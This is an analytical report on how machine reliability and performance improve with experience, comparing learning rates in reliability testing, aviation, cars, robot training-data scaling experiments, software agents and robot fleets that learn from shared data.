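NASA's *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* is less encouraging than NIST's rule of thumb. It examines 14 sets of test data and finds no improvement in four of them. In nine others, the cumulative failure rate at first fell roughly in proportion to 1/T, a learning rate of 50%, but the machine then settled at a substantial constant failure rate. The improvement typically lasted for only about six failures and ended a quarter to a half of the way through the test.

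A fast improvement followed by a plateau can look like a steady power law. Suppose a machine fails six times in its first 100 hours. Engineers then fix the faults, and it fails once every 200 hours after that. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, its cumulative failure rate falls from 6 to 0.56 failures per 100 hours. A straight line between those two points on a log-log plot has a b of 0.52, well within NIST's usual range, although the machine stopped improving after 100 hours. Extending the line to 100,000 hours would predict only a third of the actual failures. A robot operator can avoid this mistake by plotting the failure rate for each month or software version separately.

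Jaaskelainen (1982), an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that if each round of testing and fixing cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, the Duane plot is curved instead of straight. If the rounds are also equally long, the failure rate falls exponentially with test time. He found that models of this kind agreed well with practice. The power law is a reasonable default for a test program, but the data don't support assuming that it always holds.

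### Airliners

Commercial aviation comes closest to repeating Duane's process on machines in everyday service. Investigators try to find the cause of nearly every serious crash, and regulators can order every operator of that aircraft model to make the same fix.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that an airline passenger's chance of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Over the same half-century, total boardings since commercial flights began grew by a factor of roughly 20 to 30. These figures imply a learning rate of about 55%, far above NIST's range.

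Flying experience probably doesn't explain all of the fall in risk. The risk fell fairly steadily, by about 7% a year, while the cumulative total also grew steadily, so Sahal's identity would produce a straight experience curve whatever the cause. Aircraft also gained better engines, navigation and collision warnings, many of which came from research and from other industries. A 55% learning rate also implies an exponent b above 1, and a learner that only memorizes past failures could not sustain such a steep decline in an environment that never runs out of new ones.

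The aviation record shows that a fleet can keep getting safer for decades without an obvious plateau. This improvement depends on an unusual amount of work per failure, since an investigation can take a year or more. A robot company whose machines drop thousands of parcels a day could not investigate each drop that way.

### Cars

Road deaths have a longer record and a much less regular curve. The death rates below come from US government statistics, and the cumulative distances are approximate sums of the government's yearly estimates.

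| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Cumulative miles driven (trillions) | Learning rate since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 24 | 0.3 | |
| 1960 | 5.1 | 13 | 25% |
| 1970 | 4.7 | 22 | 8% |
| 2013 | 1.1 | 118 | 46% |

The average learning rate for the whole period is about 30%, but no one could have used it to forecast the 1960s. Americans drove more miles in that decade than in any before it, but the death rate hardly changed. The rate fell much faster after Congress authorized federal safety standards for new cars in 1966 and, later, as states required seat belt use and enforced drunk-driving laws more strictly. It then rose from 1.1 in 2013 to about 1.4 in 2021, despite another 25 trillion miles of driving.

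Drivers learn from their own miles, but new drivers keep replacing experienced ones and have to start over. Other drivers benefit little from a crash unless someone studies many crashes and changes the cars, roads or laws. Officials got the evidence they needed for such changes from miles driven, but could ignore it for years.

Fuel economy also did not improve with experience. The Federal Highway Administration's *Vehicle Registrations, Fuel Consumption, and Vehicle Miles of Travel as Indices* shows that Americans drove 56% more miles in 1970 than in 1960, while average miles per gallon fell by about 3%. Gasoline was cheap, so carmakers had little reason to use their experience to make cars more efficient.

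The "Automotive" entry in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* looks strange. Its exponent of 2.83, the largest of the 51, would mean a learning rate of 86%. The entry relates a measure of performance to the distance people have driven. Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies* (2023), which hosts a copy of the data, lists the unit as gallons per mile, so the entry concerns fuel use, not safety.

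The performance measure improved by 7.6% a year over 21 years of data, or 4.6-fold in all. Cumulative distance grew by only 2.7% a year, so it did not double in that time. As with milk, including an estimate of experience from before the data began inflates the exponent. If the total had started from zero in the first year of data, it would have doubled almost five times, and the same improvement would give a learning rate of 27%.

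The 4.6-fold improvement is itself doubtful, because miles per gallon rose by only 28% between 1960 and 1989 in FHWA's index. The automotive series may cover something other than the average vehicle on the road, or its label or dates may be wrong. Either way, it shouldn't count as evidence that machines can have learning rates above 80%.

### Performance without production

A machine's performance can also improve before anyone makes it in quantity. Magee, an engineer at MIT, defines a performance metric as a ratio of output to input, such as watts per kilogram (Magee 2007). Triulzi and Magee fitted such metrics against calendar time in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (2020). An exponential trend accounted for 73 to 99% of the variation in the metrics' logarithms. The table shows five of the 30 technologies, most of which matter for robots.

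| Technology | Measure | Years of data | Improvement per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 44% | 2 |
| Cameras | Sensitivity | 1987–2008 | 17% | 4 |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7% | 10 |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 6% | 12 |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3% | 22 |

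The parts that let a robot see and compute have improved much faster than the parts that let it move. These rates of improvement are for record-setting examples, because Triulzi and Magee left out any observation that did not beat the previous best. Ordinary products may lag well behind, and a series made only of records cannot show a decline.

Production contributed little to the improvement of some of the 30 technologies. The highest temperature at which a material is known to superconduct (carry current without resistance) rose by about 10% a year from 1970 to 1995, largely because physicists discovered a new family of materials in 1986. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites Jeffrey Funk and Magee's study of technologies that improved quickly with little or no commercial production as a reason to doubt that experience is necessary. It also cites a study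 by Magee and colleagues in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

These cases support "learning by thinking" over learning by doing, at least for an early technology. They are weaker evidence about reliability, because a laboratory can set a record with one sample in one test, but measuring how often a product fails requires many machines and a lot of time.

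### Physical limits

Performance also differs from cost in how soon it runs into physical limits. A cell made only of silicon can convert at most about 29.4% of sunlight into electricity. The laboratory record was about 25% in 2003 and almost 28% in 2025, a period in which cumulative shipments of solar modules doubled ten times. Efficiency thus rose by only about 1% per doubling, but the gap between the record and the limit shrank by almost 10% per doubling. A forecaster could describe the same record as near-stagnation or as steady progress. (Since laboratories set these records, neither number measures what factories learned from production.)

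A new design can raise the limit on a solar cell's efficiency. Putting a second material on top of the silicon raises it above 40%, and progress can then speed up again.

Cars are much further from their theoretical limit. *Mileage efficiency and relative emission of automotive vehicles* (2015) finds that the distance cars travel on their fuel rose, on average, from around 4.5% to more than 9% of the ideal distance that fuel could provide. Manufacturers had similar results even though some had built far more cars than others, which suggests that a company's own production experience mattered less than the technology and regulations they all shared. The practical limit is much lower than the ideal. *Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability* (2026) fits engine efficiency over time with a logistic curve, which levels off.

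Robots have a comparable floor on their failure rate. If one delivery in 1,000 fails because the customer gave the wrong address, better driving cannot bring the failure rate below 0.1%. To measure learning, an operator has to separate these failures from the ones the robot could have avoided.

### Choosing what to measure

Robot developers usually report success rates, which can't exceed 100% and so make late progress look small. A robot that improves from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% gains nine percentage points and then less than one, but its failure rate falls tenfold each time. The failure rate is better to plot because it can follow a power law for as long as the robot keeps improving.

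Failure rates understate progress when a robot can barely do a task. Going from 1% success to 10% is a big advance, but it only lowers the failure rate from 99% to 90%. An experience curve for reliability should therefore start once the robot usually succeeds. Fitting the curve also requires observed failures.

Capability is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. A developer can choose a list of tasks in advance and count how many the robot masters, but the count stops being informative once the robot can do every task on the list. Testing each new version on the same list at least prevents the developer from adding easy tasks to make progress look faster.

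Cost is a poor substitute for reliability or performance, since a machine's price can fall while it does the same work, and a machine can improve in ways its price doesn't reflect. Farmer and Lafond complain that units that keep the same meaning over time are hard to find. Television sets got much better as they got cheaper, so a price curve understates their progress. Making electricity cleaner and safer raised the cost of coal and nuclear power, so that improvement looks like a setback on a cost curve. The same would happen on a chart of robot prices if a robot maker added a second camera to prevent accidents.

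A robot can also look more reliable than it is if its records leave out human interventions. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, describes systems with few reported collisions that depend on an engineer who keeps restarting them. He proposes that developers report how often people intervene, how long they control the robot remotely and how much work each recovery takes. He has not yet tested whether these measures predict later failures.

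### Does a learning robot meet Duane's conditions?

Unlike the machines Duane studied, a robot can receive fixes as software updates and record what its sensors detected before a failure. An engineer with a broken generator had to work backward from the damaged parts.

A robot can learn from a failure only if the robot or its operator notices it. A generator that stops producing power is obviously broken, while a robot that puts an item in the wrong box may carry on as if it had succeeded. If the customer complains, someone still has to connect the complaint to the recording of the mistake before the robot can learn from it.

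Failures are also harder to diagnose in a robot policy than in a mechanical part. An engineer who finds a cracked bracket can make it thicker and calculate whether it will hold. A robot policy seldom has a single faulty part, so developers usually add examples of the right behavior and retrain it. They may never learn why it failed, and they have to test it to find out whether the retraining worked.

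The fix may also cause new failures elsewhere. This happens even with conventional machines. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX to offset the effect of its larger engines on the plane's handling, and that software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The risk is wider with a learned policy because retraining can change its behavior in any situation. Ando recommends testing each update for lost abilities and making sure operators can return to the previous version.

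Suppose each fix removes one type of failure but has a 40% chance of creating another that is equally common. On average, fixes would then achieve 60% as much as they would without side effects, which multiplies b by 0.6. A program's b would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, and its learning rate from 29% to 19%, the bottom of NIST's range. If each fix created an average of one equally common type of failure, the robot would never become more reliable.

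Duane's machines also ran under fairly stable conditions, while a robot's surroundings change. Ando gives the example of a hospital delivery robot that knows the building but can't do its job because the elevators are overloaded or the staff have changed their routines. If such changes keep introducing new kinds of failure, some of the robot's learning only keeps its failure rate from rising.

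## How robot performance changes with more training data

Researchers measure how much a robot improves with more data by training the same kind of policy on different amounts of data and testing each version on the same tasks. If the error falls as a power of the amount of data, the exponent converts to a learning rate the same way b does. Most of the data in these experiments is demonstrations that people recorded specifically for training, and very little comes from robots doing paid work.

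### The average of many small experiments

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that reported success rates at several sizes of dataset, model or training computation. They fitted each experiment separately with

error rate = (A/D)^α + E

where D is the amount of data, α is the exponent, A is a constant and E is the error that would remain however much data the robot had. They used the same formula for model size and computation. The learning rates below apply only to the part of the error above E.

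| What varied | Fitted curves | Mean exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, all experiments | 131 | 0.276 | 17% |
| Data, familiar tasks | 15 | 0.389 | 24% |
| Data, unfamiliar tasks | 27 | 0.155 | 10% |
| Data, real robots only | 24 | 0.357 | 22% |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 16% |
| Computation | 24 | 0.141 | 9% |

The overall figure for data is close to Wright's 20% for airframes, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks matters more. At these exponents, cutting the removable error by 90% takes about 370 times as much data on familiar tasks and about 2.8 million times as much on unfamiliar ones.

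The individual fits are weak evidence. The formula has three adjustable constants, and some experiments tested only three sizes, so a curve could pass close to every point even if the true relationship were different. The largest dataset in a typical experiment was only ten times the smallest. Sartor and Thompson averaged only the exponents between 0 and 1, which left out 13% of the experiments, including any in which more data made the robot worse. All 24 curves for computation come from one paper.

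The experiments also provide little evidence about high reliability. The best success rates in each experiment averaged 67%, but Sartor and Thompson point out that factories and homes often need 99% or more.

### Why variety counts for more than hours

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separates the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data. People recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that tracked its own motion, so collecting them did not require a robot. The researchers also ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

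The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In one experiment, the researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse in every place. They trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the places, using either all the demonstrations from each place or a fraction of them. They then tested every policy in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each step, and a perfect total was 1. In other experiments, the researchers varied only the places or only the objects.

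The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of places, objects or place-object pairs in the training data. Sartor and Thompson give exponents of 0.446 to 0.844, which means each doubling cut the shortfall by 27 to 44%. These learning rates are higher than Sartor and Thompson's own average, but each curve has only six points.

Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Performance leveled off at about 50 demonstrations per place-object pair, or about 400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. Adding places helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference once there were 16.

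A likely reason is that a policy trained in one kitchen can come to depend on details that never change there, such as the lighting or the color of the table. More demonstrations in that kitchen repeat the same details, while a demonstration somewhere else shows that they don't matter. This fits the theory that learning slows as new situations run out.

It also means robot-hours can be a misleading measure of experience. Suppose a robot's error falls by 30% each time the number of sites doubles, and more hours at the same sites don't reduce it. If an operator doubles its cumulative hours every year but adds only 20% more sites, the error will fall by about 9% a year. A forecaster who plotted error against hours would find a learning rate of 9%, and would underestimate the improvement if the operator began adding sites faster.

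Guided by these results, four people spent an afternoon collecting 50 demonstrations per task in each of 32 places for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The resulting policies succeeded in 88% and 90% of trials in new places. For the mouse task, the fitted curve implies that raising the score from 0.93 to 0.99 would take 37 times as many place-object pairs (1,191 instead of 32), but the researchers did not test this prediction. They trained a separate policy for each task, so the experiments don't show how data from one task would help with another.

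### Learning from videos of people

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used much more data. The researchers, mainly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained a policy on 20,854 hours of video from cameras worn by people using their hands in homes, shops, workshops and factories. Software estimated how each person's wrists and fingers moved, and the policy learned to predict those movements. The researchers then trained it on a small number of robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task.

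For the scaling experiment, they used 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. The prediction error on videos the policy had not seen closely followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

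Under this formula, each doubling of the data subtracts about 0.002 from the error, whereas a power law would remove a fixed percentage of it. A power law through the two endpoints would have an exponent of 0.16 and a learning rate of 10%. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it would reach zero error at about 3 million hours.

The error in the formula measures how well the policy predicts human hand movements. To test whether robots also improved, Zheng and colleagues ran each version on five tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, which implies an exponent of 0.29 and a learning rate of 18%. This estimate is much less certain than the fit for prediction error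 because it uses only two endpoints and at most a few dozen trials per task.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that prediction error is a good guide to how well a robot will work. But if five versions of a model all improve with data, almost any two measures of progress will correlate strongly across them. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found that prediction error often did not match real performance, and used testers' scores instead. An error of a few millimeters is harmless while a hand crosses a table but can ruin a grasp, and an average over all movements gives both errors the same weight. A learning rate for prediction error therefore should not be used directly to forecast failures.

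*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) used a more tightly controlled experiment. It trained the same model with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 or 7,831 hours of human video, keeping the robot data, simulation data and number of training steps fixed. Success on four real tasks, with 20 trials each, rose with each increase in video. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the gains came from the added video rather than longer training.

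It is less clear how far these results extend. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) raises the question of how much of EgoScale's gain depends on its robot having a humanlike hand with 22 movable joints. But Zheng and colleagues found that human video, together with a little data from the new robot, raised success by over 30 percentage points on a robot with three-fingered hands. Transfer to grippers that look nothing like a hand remains harder.

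### Half a million hours

The robotics company Generalist has trained on far more data than any of these researchers. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a dataset of 270,000 hours that was growing by 10,000 hours a week. The company pretrained models on different fractions of the dataset, trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, and found that error in predicting the next action followed a power law in the amount of pretraining data. The announcement's text doesn't give the exponent, so it doesn't provide a learning rate.

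Generalist also found that success rates on real robots rose with more pretraining. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data increased, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. A learning curve can therefore flatten because the model is too small, even if more data would help a larger one.

Generalist's next model, GEN-1, came out in April 2026 after training on more than 500,000 hours of data. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks where GEN-0 had reached 64% and a model without pretraining 19%. Each result took about an hour of robot data. GEN-1 also packed blocks over 1,800 times in a row without help. The company says not every task it tried reached 99%.

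The failure rate of Generalist's robots fell from 36% to 1% while the dataset roughly doubled. Crediting the data alone would imply a learning rate of about 97%, but Generalist also used more computation, improved its training methods and let the model learn from its own attempts. These changes probably account for much of the improvement, so the result doesn't give a learning rate for data. It is evidence that robots can become far more reliable without a comparable increase in hours of data.

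The table compares the experiments that allow an estimate of the learning rate.

| Experiment | What varied | Range | Measure | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson | Mostly demonstrations | Typically tenfold | Task failures | 17% |
| *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | Places and objects | 1 to 32 | Shortfall in task score | 27–44% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hours of human video | 1,000 to 20,000 | Prediction error | About 10% |
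| Zheng and colleagues | Hours of human video | 1,000 to 20,000 | Shortfall in task score | About 18% |

### Substitutes for robot-hours

A person who controls a robot remotely can produce at most one hour of data per hour of work. Human video is cheaper because people already use their hands all day. GEN-0 and GEN-1 were pretrained only on recordings from devices that people wore, with no robot data. Zheng and colleagues needed a little robot data to connect human movements to the robot's joints. After training on 50 hours of matched human demonstrations and four hours of robot data, their policy learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. Versions that left out either the large video dataset or the matched data failed.

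More varied training data also seems to make human video more useful. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, found that when it pretrained its models on more diverse data, they represented human and robot movements more similarly and did better on generalization tests that relied on human video.

Training on ordinary images also improves robot performance. The water-pouring policy scored 0.90 when its vision system had already been trained on a large collection of images, and 0.03 when the vision system was trained only on the demonstrations. A robot can therefore benefit from a large amount of data that no robot collected, starting in its first hour of operation.

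Simulation can produce data as fast as computers allow. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Simulation is less reliable for handling objects, because small errors in modeling friction or contact can make a grasp fail. Even so, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that could perform a task with a real robot after a demonstration in a simulator, although its pretraining included no simulation. Given a single demonstration, usually from a person, the model succeeded 59% of the time on ten short, simple tasks. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%.

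More training data can also make a robot perform worse. The Decoder reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model got worse when the company added data of lower average quality without quality labels, but kept improving when each example was labeled. Deployed robots produce many clumsy or failed attempts, so an operator that keeps them all without labeling them could lose some of the benefit of the extra data.

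### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain (February 2026) reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They judged robots by reliability, speed, cost and how well they coped with new objects and places.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Regular commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses, underwater inspection |
| Limited real-world use | Delivering food, transporting people inside buildings |
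| Works in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the lab with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Only fragments work | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

Robots were most reliable in settings that suited them. Roboticists estimate that warehouse picking is more than 99% reliable, and perhaps as much as 99.9%. DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. But towels are uniform, and Physical Intelligence's success rate was 95% on T-shirts and shorts but only 75% on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain consider adapting to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and advise assuming that a robot can't do this until someone demonstrates it.

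Capabilities have advanced quickly since then. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) describes a model that combines skills from different tasks and could fold laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the creator of a set of household challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected tasks such as using a key to require a sense of touch, but enough demonstrations made up for its absence. The robots still don't complete these tasks reliably. Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average success rate on the challenges at about 52%.

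Robots score much lower on measures that cover a wider range of tasks than they do in a company's best results. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports Stanford University's estimate that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That figure is compatible with Generalist's 99% success rate because Generalist chose a few tasks and trained its model on each.

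### Does deployment produce useful data?

Nearly all of these scaling experiments measure the effect of what developers put into a model before deployment. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Teach and Grow* that a robot's later progress depends instead on the experience it can reuse. In their system, a general AI model turns a few demonstrations into a library of skills and keeps notes on what went wrong. The model never changes, so the robot improves only by adding to the library and the notes.

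They propose that the error on related future tasks follows

error = E∞ + A X^(-α)

where E∞ is the lowest error the robot can reach and X is its reusable experience. To calculate X, one gives each past experience a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how reliable it is, how much it adds to what the robot has already seen, and whether the robot can find and apply it in a new scene. Ten thousand repetitions of one motion might add less to X than ten different repairs. They expect the amount of teaching each new task requires to fall in the same way.

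This is a hypothesis, and Nie and colleagues do not estimate α. They describe a test that keeps the AI model and tools fixed, lets the robot accumulate experience, and measures its error on later tasks at several points. The researchers would have to choose the weights in advance, because otherwise they could adjust X until almost any record fitted the formula.

The roboticist Chris Paxton doubts that most deployments produce much experience of this kind. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* (2026), he argues that customers need success rates of roughly 97 to 99.9%, and that the easiest way to reach them is to restrict the task. A company might keep the lighting constant, limit the range of parts and put every part in the same position. The robot then works well because it rarely encounters anything new, so it learns little from its recordings that would help with the next job. Recordings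 of failures are the most useful, but they become rarer as the robot improves.

Paxton shows how much a narrow deployment leaves out by counting the possible arrangements of a two-armed mobile robot and the objects around it. The robot's position takes 18 numbers to describe, and each object adds six. If each number can take only ten values, there are 10^24 arrangements with one object and 10^78 with ten. The count exaggerates the difficulty, because most arrangements are irrelevant and a policy that generalizes does not need to see every one, but it shows why repeating one job can't cover the other arrangements.

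His example of slow progress is a robot from the Chinese company Xiaomi that installs self-tapping nuts. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, so its failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2%, a factor of almost five. At a 20% learning rate, such a drop would take about 140 times as much experience. Xiaomi's engineers may also have changed the method or the equipment, so the example doesn't show how much the robot's own experience contributed. It does show that a robot can improve quickly at a narrow task, but not whether the improvement carries over to other tasks.

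Skild AI, which sells robot software, argues in *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* that narrow deployments can be useful in combination. It agrees that thousands more recordings of a robot opening the same bottle may teach that robot little. But it says a general model that learns from bottle-opening robots, delivery robots and assembly arms gets varied experience, even if each robot's work is repetitive. The next customer's robot then starts from a better model. This is consistent with the finding that new places and objects help more than repetition.

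Skild AI has a commercial interest in this argument. It has more than 60 paying customers and annualized revenue of $100 million, and it presents its deployments as an advantage over competitors. It gives no measurements of how much data from one customer has helped another. Paxton partly agrees with Skild AI. He thinks homes offer enough variety and expects data from many more robots to solve the problem eventually, provided companies share it.

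Physical Intelligence (2026) reports a more direct test. Its partner Weave, whose robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, compared two versions of the same model, one pretrained with Weave's data and one without. The version with Weave's data missed 42% fewer grasps per load and needed 50% fewer human interventions. Another partner, Ultra, found that its robots packed more orders per hour when pretraining included Ultra's data.

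These are good signs that a customer's data can improve a robot even after the usual training for its task. But neither comparison includes the amount of data the company added, so they can't be used to calculate a learning rate. Each partner also tested only its own kind of work. To test Skild AI's claim, a developer could train one general model with data from its existing customers and one without, then compare how much extra training each needs at a new customer's site.

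### Software agents that improve as they work

Software agents provide a cleaner measurement of learning after deployment because they can work for many hours without breaking anything. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, covers 134 tasks in areas such as programming, science and games. Each of five AI models attempted every task three times, with 12 hours per attempt and feedback as it worked. The agents worked for about 38,000 hours in total, including longer runs and other tests.

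The average of the best scores so far followed an S-shaped curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, Smax is the score at which the curve levels off, tmid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β controls how steep the curve is. When t is much larger than tmid, the gap between S and Smax shrinks approximately as t^(-β), so the later part of the curve resembles Wright's law with a floor on the error. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point out of 100.

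The gains slowed while scores were still far below a perfect 100. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. The first doubling of time closed 11% of the gap to 100, and the second closed 8%. Scores on individual tasks rose much less regularly than the average, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

An agent that runs for longer also has more chances to get lucky. To separate luck from learning, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts with no memory of the earlier ones. The continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1 on average. Experience helped, but most of the final score didn't depend on remembering more than two hours of work.

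Newer models also learned faster. On 18 tasks where models started with similar scores, the amount the leading models gained in two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. If robots follow the same pattern, their learning rate could rise as models improve, and a curve fitted to older robots would underestimate newer ones.

Robots have a harder problem than these agents in two respects. *EdgeBench* scores an agent by its best result so far, so failed attempts don't lower its score. In one task, only 27 of an agent's 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. A warehouse robot's customers care about its average performance, so every parcel it drops counts against it. The agents also learned within a single task, and the benchmark does not test whether they could use that experience on the next one. A robot fleet would have to apply what it learned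 to new jobs and to other robots.

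## Learning in factories compared with learning shared across a robot fleet

A factory keeps its experience in its workers, procedures and tools, and can lose some of it or fail to pass it on. A robot fleet can store what it learns in a file and copy that file to every robot. Pooled learning means training one shared policy on the experience of many robots and sending the result back to all of them.

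### What factories forget and pass on

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied 16 American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War. An ordinary experience curve gives equal weight to every ship a yard has ever built. They let experience fade instead:

experience this month = λ × experience last month + new output

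Here λ is the share of experience that survives a month, estimated at about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would keep only about 3% of its experience after a year. Yards that opened later started out more productive than the early ones had, but once running, they didn't seem to benefit from what other yards learned. The rate of forgetting is uncertain, and Thompson later put it at only about 4 to 6% a month for the same shipbuilding program.

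In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard found a similar pattern in Lockheed's records of the labor used to build each L-1011, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed delivered 41 of them in 1974 but only 8 in 1978, and the labor per plane rose as output fell. An ordinary experience curve can't explain this, because cumulative output never falls. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience each month, which would leave 61% after a year. Experience with the original model also carried over only partly to a later version.

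Forgetting limits how far a factory can improve at a steady rate of output. If it makes q units a month and retains a share λ of its experience from one month to the next, its experience levels off at q/(1 − λ), which is 25 months of output when λ is 0.96. Lockheed's experience would have leveled off at about 85 planes' worth at its 1974 pace and about 17 at its 1978 pace. Falling from the first level to the second would undo more than two doublings of experience.

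A factory stores what it learns in its equipment and procedures as well as in its workers' memories. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, tracked defects in nearly 200,000 cars at one assembly plant. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. When the plant added a second shift, the new workers' defect rate started near the first shift's rate at the time, although they had not spent those weeks building the cars. Most of the knowledge must therefore have been in the equipment and procedures that the second shift inherited.

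Companies can also learn from their rivals. Irwin and Klenow found that a memory chip company learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a rival making one. A company with a tenth of the world's output would still get about three-quarters of its effective experience from rivals, because they made nine chips for every one of its own and each counted about a third as much. Foreign rivals contributed as much per chip as domestic ones.

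### How a fleet learns

In a typical robot fleet that learns from its own work, each robot runs the current policy and records what its cameras saw, how its joints moved and whether it succeeded. It sends these recordings to a central computer, which retrains the policy on a mixture of old and new data and sends the new version back. Robots switch to the new version between attempts, so that no recording mixes the behavior of two policies. (Tesla and Waymo also use recordings from many cars to improve shared software.)

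*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this loop on robots from AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. One, two or four robots practiced restocking groceries for three hours, and people took over when a robot was about to fail. The final failure rate was 19.5% with one robot, 11.3% with two and 7.5% with four, so doubling the fleet cut failures by about 38% on average.

Larger fleets also reached 80% success sooner. One robot took 174 minutes, two took 127 and four took 72. Pan and colleagues describe this speedup as close to linear, but the four robots together needed 287 robot-minutes of experience, 65% more than the single robot. One possible reason is that the central computer had less time to train on each recording.

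### The experiment with up to 96 robots

Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, ran a much larger test. The team came from Tsinghua University, the computing company Infinigence AI and AgiBot, which made the robots and so has a commercial interest in the result. The robots had two arms and worked at tables on five tasks:

- putting two flowers and a leaf into a vase
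- folding a T-shirt
- plugging in a charger, unplugging a phone from its cable and putting the phone in its place
- attaching two screws to a stool with a screwdriver
- packing a phone, its case, a manual, a cable and a charger into a box and closing the lid

The researchers trained a separate policy for each task, first on human demonstrations and then on people's corrections as the robots worked. The robots then practiced on their own, without demonstrations or corrections, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the objects.

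In this last stage the policy imitated only successful attempts, and failures determined which parts of those attempts it trained on most. After a failure, the software took up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end, found the ten most similar segments in the fleet's successes, and used them more often in training. If a robot failed to get the lid onto the box, for example, the policy trained more on attempts in which a lid went on properly. With 16 robots, phone packaging succeeded 86.7% of the time with this search and 64.2% without it.

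Within each task, every robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of the fleet's size, so total experience grew in proportion to the number of robots. The researchers then tested each policy 60 times on each of two other robots of the same model, which had supplied no training data. The table shows each policy's success rate over these 120 trials.

| Task | Before fleet practice | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
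|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3% | | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | | | |
| Folding | 85.8% | | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | | | |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | | | |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | | | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | | |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With the largest fleet for each task, the average failure rate fell from 19.0% to 2.7%. The robots also did better than people who controlled them remotely. Six operators averaged 75% on phone packaging, with individual results from 25% to 95%.

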